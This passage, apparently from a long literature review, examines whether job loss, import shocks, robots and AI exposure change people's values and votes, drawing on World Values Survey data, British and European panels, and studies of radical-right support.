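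Researchers also disagree about whether tolerant values come before democracy. In the same account, Ruck says that openness to diversity came before stable democracy, and that installing democratic institutions does not necessarily create a democratic culture, as American policy in Iraq assumed it would in 2003. In *Democracy by Demand*, Dahlum and Knutsen allow for lasting differences between countries and for the possibility that democracy shapes values. They find that self-expression values neither bring about democracy nor stabilise it, but that experience of democracy strengthens those values. If adults become more tolerant under democracy, both findings could arise from the same history, because Ruck's method would date the change to the decades in which those adults were born. If Dahlum and Knutsen are right, democratic institutions might help preserve tolerance when wages fall, but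 tolerant citizens would not be enough to preserve democracy.

### Growing apart while growing richer

Inglehart always thought income was only part of the explanation. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, compared 65 societies and found that development moves values in a predictable direction, but that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past also has a lasting effect. Members of different religions within a society differed much less than societies did from each other, so people seem to absorb this heritage from schools and the media as well as from their own religion. Political systems show a similar pattern. Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy*, examined 221 modern and historical nations and found that those with related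 languages have had more similar levels of democracy, especially in the last 50 years, even after accounting for geographic distance.

Between 1981 and 2022, World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures diverged on 27 of 40 questions, above all on tolerance and obedience. If wealth had the same effect everywhere, countries that grew rich should have become more alike. The spread between countries in whether people consider homosexuality justifiable more than doubled. In Australia, the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Much of the divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant while average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. The divergence slowed over time, and among 33 countries surveyed in each of the last three full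 decades, answers differed no more in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike in their values. The standardised link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first survey wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar incomes also had similar values throughout the period. But richer countries had more distinctive values only in some regions. The relationship was clear in Europe but not significant in Asia or Africa.

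Canada and Hong Kong illustrate the difference. Income per head was about $25,000 in both in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The incomes are in current dollars, and American prices rose by about half over the period, so the real gain was closer to a third. Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, but similar incomes still did not produce similar values.

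Researchers disagree about whether questions designed around Western changes in values work equally well elsewhere. Eduard Bomhoff and Man-Li Gu argued that Welzel's theory does not work in Asia, and Welzel replied that the same surveys, properly analyzed, show it working there as it does in the West. In their rejoinder, *East Asian Exceptionalism* (2012), Bomhoff and Gu still questioned how well the self-expression index applies to East Asia. The individual answers about homosexuality and obedience do not depend on that index, so the divergence would remain even if Bomhoff and Gu were right.

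These regional differences make it unlikely that scarcity in an AI economy would reverse changes in values uniformly across countries. If wages fell, a country that became tolerant mainly because its people grew secure might lose that tolerance, while one that became tolerant through its schools, laws and contact with its neighbours might keep it for much longer. We cannot tell which description fits Western Europe from surveys taken while most countries were growing richer.

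Governments may also influence people's values. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that between 1990 and 2014 the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western Europe in their support for personal freedom and equal opportunity, while a gap opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours. They argue that leaders outside the Union encouraged people to take pride in not being Western, and that rejecting tolerance became part of that identity. As evidence that this could happen in good times, they note that output per head more than quadrupled in both Russia and Turkey between 1990 and 2011. In Inglehart's inflation-adjusted figures, however, Russian income collapsed and then recovered to only about 8 percent above its 1990 level by 2011. Turkey had no comparable collapse, so it is the better example of how people might not become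 more tolerant as they grow richer.

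## Following the same people through job loss and recession

British workers who have recently lost their jobs are more hostile to the European Union than other workers are, but most of that difference existed before the job loss. In *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, Upward and Wright (2024) used surveys that had questioned the same people for years. On a five-point scale, workers who lost their jobs were 0.18 points more hostile than other workers in the first year after the loss. They were already 0.17 points more hostile in the year before it, and 0.11 points more hostile more than six years before. A single survey taken after the loss would miss this earlier difference, and could make it look as though losing a job turns people against foreign institutions.

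A panel study can expose this kind of mistake, so it is the sharpest test of whether scarcity changes a given person. The calculation is a subtraction:

effect of job loss = (change among people who lost their jobs) − (change among similar people who did not)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups, but it also removes any change they share. If fear of AI made the whole workforce equally more authoritarian, including people whose jobs were safe, the estimated effect would be zero. This seriously limits the method as a test of Inglehart and Norris's theory, in which a worsening economy can worry people who have lost nothing themselves.

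Panels also lose members. Of the 9,909 people in Upward and Wright's data who gave full interviews in 1991, only 38 percent also took part in the larger survey that replaced the original one in 2009. According to *Longitudinal association between adolescent work values and mental health and well-being*, the Youth Development Study, an American panel that began with schoolchildren, shrank from 1,105 members to 688 by 2011, and men, non-white people and poorer people were more likely to drop out. Suppose 20 of 100 laid-off workers become more authoritarian, and half of those 20 stop answering while everyone else stays. The panel would then show a change in 10 of 90 people, or 11 percent instead of 20.

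People's survey answers also fluctuate temporarily. In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined American panels that had interviewed people three times. On most questions, people whose answers had changed tended to return to their earlier answers. Lasting change occurred mainly in public behaviour and in beliefs about prominent issues. This supports the socialization hypothesis's claim that adults' values are stable. But most people in such panels don't experience anything as drastic as permanently losing their livelihood, so studies of people who do are more informative.

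### Job loss in Britain since 1991

Upward and Wright studied 2,481 job losses among British workers aged 20 to 60. Nearly nine in ten were redundancies and the rest were dismissals. They excluded the end of temporary jobs, because workers can expect it. They gave more weight to members of the comparison group who most resembled the people who lost jobs in pay, education, work history and earlier political support. In effect, a worker in that group with an 8 percent chance of losing her job counted about twice as much as one with a 4 percent chance.

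A year after losing their jobs, more than 40 percent of the workers had no earnings, and the median fall in pay was 42 percent, close to the fall in average Russian income between 1989 and 1998. After ten years they still earned over 20 percent less than the comparison group, but their mental well-being had recovered within four years.

The table gives the estimated effects, in percentage points for the first four rows and in points on a scale from 1 to 5 for the last two.

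| Outcome | Sample average | First year | Years 1–3 | Years 3–6 | After year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the governing party | 32% | −2.1 | −2.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Supports a left-wing party | 39% | +0.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Supports no party | 24% | +0.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Supports a fringe party (England) | 6% | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right-wing economic views | 2.66 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
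| Opposition to the EU | 2.86 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

People who lost their jobs became less likely to support whichever party was in power, and some stopped supporting any party for a while. Their economic views also shifted slightly to the left, on questions such as whether ordinary people get their fair share of the nation's wealth and whether the state should own major industries. Only these three changes were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and not in every period. Job losers did not move to fringe parties in any lasting way.

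People with more left-wing views did not turn to left-wing parties. One likely reason is that Labour governed from 1997 to 2010, about half the period, so a worker who blamed the government for losing her job in those years would have turned against a left-wing party.

The evidence against a populist reaction has some weaknesses. The fringe category includes every English party except the three largest, so a move to the anti-EU UK Independence Party could cancel out a move away from the Greens. Among people with weak party ties, support for fringe parties rose by 1.8 points in the first year but then faded. The estimate for opposition to the EU after six years is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.06 to +0.24, includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original difference between the groups. Upward and Wright also did not measure whether people came to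 value obedience more or free speech less, the changes that the authoritarian reflex predicts.

Results from other panels are similar where their questions overlap. Upward and Wright cite a German study by Braakmann, in which men whose employers closed down became 6.7 percentage points less likely to support a mainstream party, while women's support hardly changed. Support for fringe parties did not rise. In several other studies, people who lost their jobs or much of their income became more supportive of welfare and redistribution.

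Upward and Wright also tested whether people were reacting to the lost income or to the loss of the job itself. When one member of a couple is laid off, household income falls for both, so if money were the cause, the partner should also turn against the government, but partners did not. In years one to three, partners' estimated support for the governing party rose by 2.2 points, with an interval from about −1.1 to +5.5, which excludes the 2.9-point fall among the job losers themselves. People who lost more than the median 42 percent of their pay also did not react much more strongly than job losers in general. Upward and Wright suggest that loss of status or self-esteem matters more than loss of income, but partners may instead have felt secure because they still had their own jobs. If status or self-esteem does matter more, a government that replaced the wages people lost to AI might still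 face their resentment.

### Routine workers and the fear of decline

Few of the workers threatened by earlier technology lost their jobs. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, studied routine workers, who do repetitive factory and office tasks that machines can take over. They still make up 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies. Their numbers have fallen mainly because more people leave these jobs and fewer enter them, while many stay until retirement. American employers seem to be responding to AI similarly, by hiring fewer beginners. The typical worker may therefore keep their job but see their occupation shrink.

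These workers are an important part of the radical right's support. *Who Is Left Behind* cites decades of research that found the lower and lower-middle classes over-represented among radical-right voters. This could be because decline made them authoritarian or because they already held views that suited these parties.

In *Automation and Political Realignment*, Buzzelli, Nicoli and Sacchi (2025) tested the first explanation with the British Household Panel Survey from 1991 to 2008, the older of the two surveys that Upward and Wright used. They followed routine workers whose careers took different paths and measured their values on two scales, one from socialist to laissez-faire views of the economy and the other from libertarian to authoritarian views.

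| Path | Economic values | Libertarian or authoritarian values |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in routine work | No main finding | No significant authoritarian turn |
| Lost the job | More support for redistribution | No main finding |
| Moved up to a better job | More laissez-faire | More libertarian |

The failure to find a shift toward authoritarian values is more convincing because the researchers had expected one. In an earlier conference abstract, *Structural economic changes and political realignment*, Buzzelli had predicted that routine workers would become more socially conservative if they kept their jobs or slipped into low-skilled work, mostly because they had lost status. But a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a small change. The data also end in 2008, before the longest-lasting effects of the financial crisis and the rise of the UK Independence Party.

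On economic questions, the results fit a simple account of self-interest. People who lose their jobs want more redistribution, and people who do well want less. The shift toward libertarian views among people who moved up is harder to explain. Security might make people more tolerant, as Inglehart believed. But a better job also brings different colleagues and perhaps further education, and people whose outlook is already changing may be more likely to seek such a job. In a separate British panel study, however, people who rose in class became modestly more conservative about the economy and did not change their non-economic attitudes, according to Poliscidata's summary, *British Class Mobility Fails To Shift Non-economic Political Preferences*.

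Buzzelli and colleagues also investigated status anxiety, using the International Social Survey Programme, which questions each person only once. They used structural equation models, which estimate how much of a correlation could run through an intermediate step. In the simplest case, the indirect part is a product:

indirect part = (increase in status anxiety with automation risk) × (increase in authoritarian values with status anxiety, at a given risk)

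Buzzelli and colleagues found that status anxiety explained little of the correlation between automation risk and authoritarian values. It did more to explain why routine workers favoured socialist economic policies. Because each person was surveyed only once, the models cannot show whether the anxiety came before the values.

Kurer had reached a different conclusion about votes, using panels from Britain, Germany and Switzerland to compare three paths out of routine work. Such comparisons are difficult because a person's income or outlook one year can affect both her next job and her later vote. To reduce this problem, Kurer used marginal structural models, which give more weight to people whose career paths were unlikely given their histories, so that the groups on different paths have similar histories. The method can't correct for anything the surveys didn't record.

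In Kurer's analysis, a sense of falling behind other groups increased support for conservative and especially right-wing populist parties, while unemployment and acute hardship did not. As Upward and Wright summarise the contrast, workers who kept routine jobs moved towards the populist right, while those who lost their jobs moved towards traditional left-wing parties or stopped supporting any party. Kurer adds that ordinary welfare policy may therefore do little to reduce support for right-wing populists.

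This also complicates Upward and Wright's results, because their comparison group includes routine workers who kept their jobs. If those workers were drifting towards populist parties out of fear, job losers might show no difference from them even though both groups had moved.

Kurer and Buzzelli could both be right, because people can change their votes without changing their values. In his doctoral thesis, *Automation and Nationalism* (2024), Buzzelli found that workers harmed by automation blamed migration, not technology, for their economic worries. He suggests that automation may have changed which public issues they put first. For example, a bank clerk might always have thought immigration too high but based her vote on pensions. Once software threatens her job, she may start voting on immigration, while still giving interviewers the same opinion of it.

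Such a change would partly support Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, which is about priorities. If a scale records how strongly people agree with separate statements, the clerk's score can stay the same while the order of her priorities changes. Inglehart's four-goal question would detect this better, even though none of its goals is about jobs.

Results for routine workers may not apply to the educated workers AI could affect. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, note that research on technology and politics has neglected the many skilled workers who have made modest but steady gains in the knowledge economy. If AI ended those gains, these workers could lose more status than clerks or machine operators did.

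### Whether unemployment makes people care more about pay

Rainsford, Maloney and Popa (2019) set out a version of the scarcity hypothesis for work in *The Effect of Unemployment and Low-Quality Work Conditions on Work Values*. Under this version, harsh conditions should make people care more about the extrinsic rewards of a job, such as income and security, and less about intrinsic ones, such as creativity and independence.

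Members of the Youth Development Study answered questions about work while they were at school and again as adults, so their answers can test this. They rated ten features of a job from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important). The extrinsic features were good pay, little chance of being laid off, good chances of getting ahead, and a job that others regard highly. The intrinsic ones included making decisions, learning new things and being useful to society.

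Monica Johnson, Rayna Sage and Jeylan Mortimer used this panel to study how career troubles, including those during the recession that began in late 2007, affected work values. Unemployment led people to place less importance on pay and security, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts. This result fits *Job Values in the Young Adult Transition* (Johnson 2001), which used an earlier national panel and found that young adults' job values became more stable with age but kept changing according to the rewards they received at work.

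People may be adjusting their wishes to what they can get. An unemployed graduate can decide that a career was never so important, whereas the desert traveller in Inglehart's example cannot choose to stop wanting water. The scarcity hypothesis could therefore hold for threats to survival but not for the more moderate losses that most people in rich countries would suffer if AI lowered their pay.

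Another possible explanation is that discouraged people give lower ratings to everything. Pay could then matter less to them in absolute terms and still be their first priority. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which followed people for 11 years, found that higher national unemployment did lower people's ratings of all values.

Researchers also disagree about how unemployment should affect the value people place on the intrinsic rewards of work. Mlynek, Muehlboeck and Steiber (2025) describe two theories. In one, people get used to long unemployment, which weakens every reason to work except money. In the other, people without a job realize how much work gave them besides money. If the second is right, a guaranteed income alone might not make up for the loss of work to AI.

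### People who grow up in bad years

Adult panels cannot test the socialization hypothesis, which concerns people who were still growing up when conditions worsened. The best-known evidence comes from *Growing up in a Recession* (2014), by the economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo. They used American surveys from 1972 to 2010 to compare people whose regions had a recession when they were 18 to 25 with people whose regions did not. The first group believed more strongly that success depends on luck, supported more redistribution and tended to vote for left-wing parties. These effects were long-lasting.

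These results support Inglehart's belief that early experience has lasting effects, although the sensitive ages are later than the childhood years he emphasised. They also suggest that Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI are young enough for a bad start to change their values permanently, even if they find work later. But the change Giuliano and Spilimbergo found was greater demand for redistribution, which doesn't support the idea that insecurity makes a generation authoritarian.

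Parents' troubles can also affect younger children. *Reinforcement or compensation* (2015) compared two possibilities using families in the Great Recession. Children might learn to value what their parents' jobs provide, or they might want what their parents lack, as Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis implies. The second pattern appeared as an exception, among parents with no more than a high school education. When these parents were unemployed, their children cared more about pay and security, as the scarcity hypothesis predicts, but also more about interesting and useful work, which it does not predict.

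Johnson, Mortimer and Heckhausen (2020) followed children from adolescence into early midlife. They argue that children absorb work values from their parents at home, but that some of these values become active only when the children face the demands of their own careers. A child who was ten in 2027 might therefore show little effect of a parent's lost wages until about 2040. A test of the socialization hypothesis that stopped when the children reached voting age could miss the effect.

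Evidence on the broader values in Schwartz's list is more favourable to Inglehart. In *Changes in Young Europeans’ Values During the Global Financial Crisis*, Sortheix, Parker and colleagues (2019) compared European Social Survey answers from 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries, before and after the 2008 crisis. Security, tradition and benevolence, the concern for people one knows, became more important to young people, and conformity slightly so. Self-direction, pleasure and novelty became less important. The researchers had also expected universalism, the concern for everyone and for nature, to fall, but they do not list it among the declines.

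Their analysis controlled for whether respondents were unemployed, how hard they found it to live on their income and how high national unemployment was. The remaining change therefore reflects something broader than personal hardship, perhaps the general uncertainty that Inglehart thought could affect everyone. A panel study comparing people who lost their jobs with their neighbours would not have detected it.

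But the survey questioned new people each time, and unless the analysis adjusted for other differences between 2010 to 2014 and earlier years, their effects would be counted as effects of the crisis. The measures are also rough. Tradition was measured with two questions whose reliability was only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect. Sortheix and colleagues also mention another analysis of the same survey that found values highly stable among adults in general.

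The results for welfare spending were mixed. Interest in power, meaning status and control over people and resources, rose in countries with low social spending and fell in countries with high spending. This suggests that a safety net can reduce competition for status. But the importance people placed on tradition and benevolence rose more in the high-spending countries, contrary to what the researchers expected. If welfare spending reduces every effect of insecurity, tradition should have gained less importance there.

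The Dutch panel has the advantage of following the same adults, and its results are consistent with Inglehart's view on one important point. When national unemployment was higher, people gave universalism less importance relative to other values. The results on growth conflict with the European ones. Faster growth increased benevolence and reduced the desire for novelty, so a slump should do the reverse, but young Europeans moved towards benevolence and away from novelty after the crisis. There were also few lasting differences between cohorts, apart from a weaker interest in pleasure among people born in hard times before the 1960s. The data cover only 11 years in one country, so a few unusual years could have produced these links with the economy.

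The COVID-19 pandemic provides little evidence on this question. *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* examined business students in Slovenia, most of whom had grown up in prosperity. Lockdowns threatened people's health, restricted their movement and cost some people their jobs at the same time, so even a clear change in the students' values could not be attributed to income.

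### Sudden gains in income

If losing income changes people's values, gaining it might change them in the other direction. Lottery wins are a good test because chance decides who gets the money. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald studied winners in the British Household Panel Survey and found that the larger the win, the more likely people were to switch from left-wing to right-wing parties. This matches the panel evidence that people who lose out favour redistribution and people who do well turn against it. The finding provides little evidence about support for tolerance or free speech.

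Upward and Wright doubt how far such results apply to other changes in income, because winning a lottery is so unusual. Most winners also receive the money on top of their earnings, whereas a payment to people whose work had lost its value because of AI would replace part of their earnings.

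## Regions and occupations exposed to imports and automation

When a furniture factory closes, shopkeepers and pensioners in the town may become as anxious as the people who worked there. Researchers can detect this shared reaction by comparing whole towns, but would miss it if they only compared neighbours. Comparing towns works only if those that lost the most jobs were similar to the others before the losses.

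Places that lost factory jobs usually differed from other places beforehand. Factory towns have fewer graduates than university towns, and their residents may have been more authoritarian before any factory closed. Local attitudes might also cause the decline, for example if employers avoid places that are hostile to newcomers. Researchers therefore look for a cause of job losses that local attitudes did not influence. China's economic reforms are a good candidate, because the Chinese government did not adopt them in response to attitudes in Ohio or Coventry. Chinese exports then grew quickly in some industries and slowly in others, so the harm to each town depended on what it happened to make.

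### Chinese imports and authoritarian values

Ballard-Rosa, Jensen and Scheve (2018), in *Economic Decline, Social Identity, and Authoritarian Values in the United States*, applied this design to American commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. They measured each zone's exposure between 1991 and 2007 as follows:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's initial share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the industry's initial American market)

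Suppose the increase in Chinese imports equaled 20 percent of the initial market for furniture and 40 percent of the initial market for toys. A zone with 10 percent of its jobs in furniture and 5 percent in toys would have an exposure of 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 4. A zone with 1 percent in furniture and none in toys would have an exposure of 0.2.

American imports also depend on conditions in America. If American furniture makers were failing anyway, shops would buy more from China, and the imports would be a symptom of the decline. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Spain, as an instrument, an outside variable that isolates the part of the shock with no local cause. If Chinese toys sold well in all these countries, it was probably because Chinese factories had improved.

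In September 2017 the polling company YouGov asked 1,800 Americans how far they agreed with 18 statements. Six measured aggression towards people who break norms, six submission to authority, and six attachment to convention. The main analysis used the average answers of 1,225 white respondents.

Across all areas, imports had a small effect on authoritarian values, which was not statistically significant without the instrument. The effect was much larger in counties where more than 30 percent of the population was not white, which had about a third of respondents. In those counties, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised authoritarian values by about a third of a standard deviation. Elsewhere, the estimate was roughly half as large with the instrument and indistinguishable from zero without it. Non-white respondents did not become more authoritarian. The published version, by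 Jensen, Ballard-Rosa and Scheve (2021), also stresses the result for relatively diverse regions.

This pattern fits Inglehart and Norris's authoritarian reflex poorly, since losing a livelihood should frighten people of any group. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues explain it with a model of status. A member of the majority whose pay falls also loses standing, and can regain some of it by making minorities follow the majority's norms. In simplified form:

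extra punishment wanted = (importance of pay to status × fall in pay + fall in the group's status) × minority's share of the population ÷ desire for conformity

By this formula, the same loss of pay creates four times as much extra demand for punishment where the minority makes up 40 percent of the population as where it makes up 10 percent, because a larger minority is harder to bring into line. The formula divides by desire for conformity because someone who cares a lot about conformity needs only a little more of it to feel compensated. If no amount of punishment would make up for the loss, people in the model do not demand any extra, a limit that could matter for AI.

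The main weakness is that the researchers measured values only once, ten years after the import period ended. They tried to rule out earlier differences between counties by controlling for each county's average values in election surveys from before 2001. The result held, but those averages hardly predicted the 2017 answers once the analysis included exposure. They were probably too imprecise to remove much of the earlier differences.

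The researchers repeated the analysis with the 472 people who had not moved house for 20 years. The effect in diverse areas remained, though the estimate using the instrument was less certain. This check excludes newcomers, but more tolerant residents may have moved away. Other research found that few people moved in response to Chinese competition, so departures are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

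### The same Britons before and after

A British study by Ballard-Rosa, Malik, Rickard and Scheve (2021) also linked local import shocks to authoritarian values. Steiner and Harms cite it in *Trade shocks and the nationalist backlash in political attitudes* and try to avoid the problem of measuring values only once. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which asked the same people about the nation in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2008, a period spanning China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Their scale combined national pride, intolerance of criticism of the country and opposition to international cooperation.

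People in regions more exposed to Chinese imports became more nationalist and less favourable to the European Union. Between 2002 and 2005, imports competing with local industries grew by about 20 percent in Coventry and 7 percent in the outer east of London. Steiner and Harms's model predicts that nationalism rose 0.048 points more in Coventry, or about 5 percent of the standard deviation of individual changes over three years. This is a small effect, but repeated shocks might add up. The effect remained when the researchers excluded people who had moved, and when they used Chinese exports to other countries as an instrument.

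The evidence that individuals changed is stronger here than in the American study, but the scale doesn't measure obedience or a wish to punish nonconformists. Steiner and Harms also found no shift to the left on economic policy. Upward and Wright, using much of the same survey, did find one among people who lost their jobs, but no clear rise in hostility to the EU. Both studies can be right, because a region's decline may make all its residents more nationalist, whether or not they lose work, while losing a job may make people want more help from the state.

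However, declining local economic activity did not have the same effect as imports. The reaction was specific to foreign competition, so it may not apply to AI.

### Robots and radical-right votes

Industrial robots are closer to AI than imports are because no foreign worker takes the job. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 14 Western European countries from 1993 to 2016. Much like the trade research, it calculates each region's exposure from the region's earlier mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later installed. It uses robot adoption by the same industries in other countries as an instrument. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7 percent.

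Robots also divide people within a region. Classifying individuals by their current jobs would miss many of those who lost out. A car worker whom a robot replaced may now clean a restaurant, a job that robots threaten much less, and an unemployed person has no occupation to classify. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s:

individual exposure = growth in the country's robots × sum over occupations of (probability of holding the job × ease of automating it)

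For example, suppose a man's age, education and region would have given him a 50 percent chance of operating machines, a job with an automation score of 0.9, and a 50 percent chance of a job with a score of 0.3. His vulnerability is the average of the two scores, 0.60. A graduate in the same region with a 10 percent chance of operating machines has a vulnerability of 0.36. Exposure is vulnerability multiplied by the growth in robots, so if the number of robots grew by 20 percent over two years, their exposures would be 0.120 and 0.072. The difference is about one standard deviation in the real data, and a difference of that size raised the probability of voting for the radical right by up to 2.8 percentage points.

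The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers 13 countries from 1999 to 2015. According to Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot adoption were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th; average support for the radical right was about 5 percent.

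More exposed people also had fewer permanent contracts, worried more about unemployment and were less satisfied with democracy. Robots therefore seem to have made them feel less secure, as Inglehart's theory requires. In the 2019 paper, Anelli and colleagues compared voters who had similar occupations, gave similar answers to 21 questions about what mattered in life and held the same view of gay rights. This reduced the estimated effect of exposure on support for the radical right by only about a quarter. If exposure to robots increased that support mainly by making people more traditional and less tolerant, the effect should have fallen much further.

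The survey questions in this test may have missed the values that changed, and people who differ in exposure also differ in age, sex and education, which influence votes for other reasons. But together with Kurer's and Buzzelli's findings on routine workers, the test suggests that automation can change votes without much change in measured values. The American trade study reported an even larger effect on votes. In diverse areas, an increase of two standard deviations in import exposure made people 25 percentage points more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016.

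Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties, even though earlier studies had linked automation risk to support for redistribution. One reason may be the decline of trade unions, which used to connect factory workers to those parties. In another study, covering 15 countries from 2002 to 2018, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots because employment moved into less unionised industries. This supports one part of Inglehart's forecast, that workers would lose the organisations that once won them a welfare state.

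### Stable values in automatable occupations

Långstedt, Spohr and Hellström (2023), in *Are our values becoming more fit for artificial intelligence society?*, tested Inglehart's forecast about AI directly, reasoning that if automation makes people insecure, values in the most threatened occupations should drift away from those in safe ones. They used data on about 250,000 respondents across nine rounds of the European Social Survey and grouped occupations by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely computers were to take over each one. They counted how many people in each group rated security, conformity and tradition above independence, novelty and pleasure.

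| Year | Low-risk occupations | Medium-risk occupations | High-risk occupations | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 47.9% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 9.6 points |
| 2004 | 52.2% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 9.2 points |
| 2010 | 54.8% | 59.9% | 63.0% | 8.2 points |
| 2016 | 50.3% | 56.5% | 58.6% | 8.3 points |
| 2018 | 51.8% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 10.1 points |

People in high-risk occupations were more conservative than those in low-risk ones throughout the 16 years, largely because they had less education. The gap grew by half a point, which sampling error alone could produce. The share who rated power and achievement above concern for others, a measure of selfishness, fell from 12.6 to 10.5 percent in high-risk occupations and from 9.6 to 7.9 percent in low-risk ones.

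All three groups rose and fell together. Långstedt and colleagues attribute this to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, and a shared response to hard times would fit Inglehart's theory. But more than half of the rise between 2002 and 2010 had happened by 2004, so the crisis cannot be the main cause.

These results count against the idea that automation was already reversing European values by 2018. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI made livelihoods scarce. The analysis leaves out the unemployed and self-employed, and it classifies everyone else by current job. A car worker who became a cleaner would therefore be counted as a cleaner, and any change in his values would not appear in the results for car workers. The analysis also combines countries with strong and weak welfare states, so averaging could hide a reaction in some of them.

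### Robots, AI and religion

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, found that greater exposure to automation went with declines in religion in four datasets covering more than three million people. If automation makes people insecure, Norris and Inglehart's account of secularisation predicts the opposite, because it holds that people turn to religion when life is insecure and lose interest when it becomes safe.

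The first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the importance of religion in people's lives fell by about 3 percent per decade, while in countries with few robots it hardly changed. The difference remained after controlling for income per head and access to electricity and mobile phones. A comparison of 110 American metropolitan areas gave a similar result. The two comparisons include most of the three million respondents, but robot exposure varied only between the 68 countries and the 110 metropolitan areas, so the evidence is much weaker than would be expected from so many respondents.

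The third data set followed people in New Zealand for 11 years. Those in jobs with more "AI exposure" were less likely to believe in God, and a person's belief declined slightly when their exposure rose. But Jackson and colleagues measured exposure by how important programming was to the job. A well-paid software developer in 2015 had high exposure and little reason to fear for her livelihood, so a theory based on security would also predict that she would be less religious. The fourth data set covered 238 employees of an Indonesian factory over three weeks, and again measured contact with AI.

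Jackson and colleagues think AI takes over some of religion's practical uses. People who once prayed for a cure or a good harvest may see a machine as a more reliable source of help. In an experiment with 1,400 people, those who read about advances in AI reported less religious conviction than those who read about other scientific advances. Participants also thought AI had less to do with the laws of nature, which the researchers took to mean that AI seemed less bound by them. Participants reported how each advance had affected their faith, so the experiment measured an immediate impression rather than a lasting loss of belief.

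Most of this research therefore concerns contact with technology and does not test the effects of insecurity. The American comparison is the hardest to reconcile with Norris and Inglehart's theory. Separate research cited by Anelli and colleagues found that each additional robot reduced local employment by about six workers and that robots lowered wages, yet religion declined faster in areas where the number of robots grew faster. Unless something unrelated to robots was weakening religion in those areas, any increase in religion from lost work must have been smaller than the decrease robots caused in other ways.

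### How these results could fit together

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different values. Imports were associated with more nationalism in Britain and more authoritarian values in diverse parts of America, while the broad values in Schwartz's list stayed stable in automatable occupations, and robots were associated with less religion. These results are compatible, because a person can stop going to church and still want harsher punishment for people who ignore social norms. In the American trade study, religious people were more authoritarian, but controlling for religion did not change the effect of imports. This mixture does not resemble the wholesale return to older values that Inglehart feared.

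Chinese imports may also provoke a different reaction because they give people a foreign competitor to blame. That would explain why British regions did not react in the same way to other kinds of decline. Yet robots also increased votes for nationalist parties. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters struggle to distinguish the effects of trade from those of technology, and that these parties promise general protection from both. If so, politicians could turn anger about AI against immigrants or foreign companies even when neither had taken the jobs.

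Exposure to automation also does not necessarily make work scarce. *Does robotization affect job quality?* found no significant effect of robots on employment rates in European regions between 1995 and 2005. In Austria, the share of the population working in manufacturing fell from 16.9 to 10.8 percent between 1975 and 2020, while the share with any job rose from 56.8 to 66.1 percent. Bekhtiar (2025) presents these figures alongside the far right's vote share. A country can lose the jobs that gave some workers their standing while total employment grows, so votes in such periods may reflect status anxiety more than a threat to survival. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* reports that many people who feel they have lost political or social standing are not in personal hardship.

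Some scholars give the economy a smaller role. In Equitable Growth's *Research-based perspectives on the connection between economic policy and rising support*, the political scientist Yotam Margalit attributes support for authoritarian populists mainly to anxiety about cultural and demographic change. The studies of imports and robots cannot show how much of the overall rise in support comes from economic or cultural causes, because they compare regions or people within the same election and so miss any change that the whole country shared.

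### Jobs exposed to current AI

The robot studies end in 2016 and the study of occupational values ends in 2018, and AI threatens different people from those these studies treated as most exposed. Långstedt and colleagues put translators and home health aides in the same medium-risk group because Frey and Osborne gave them a 38 and 39 percent chance of automation, respectively. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Tang, 2026) places translators, data analysts and software developers among the most exposed to AI, and nursing aides and construction labourers among the least.

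Newer studies of AI and politics have conflicting results. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses the European Social Survey in 26 countries and finds that people in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people in exposed occupations in Western Europe gave less support to redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more to the mainstream right.

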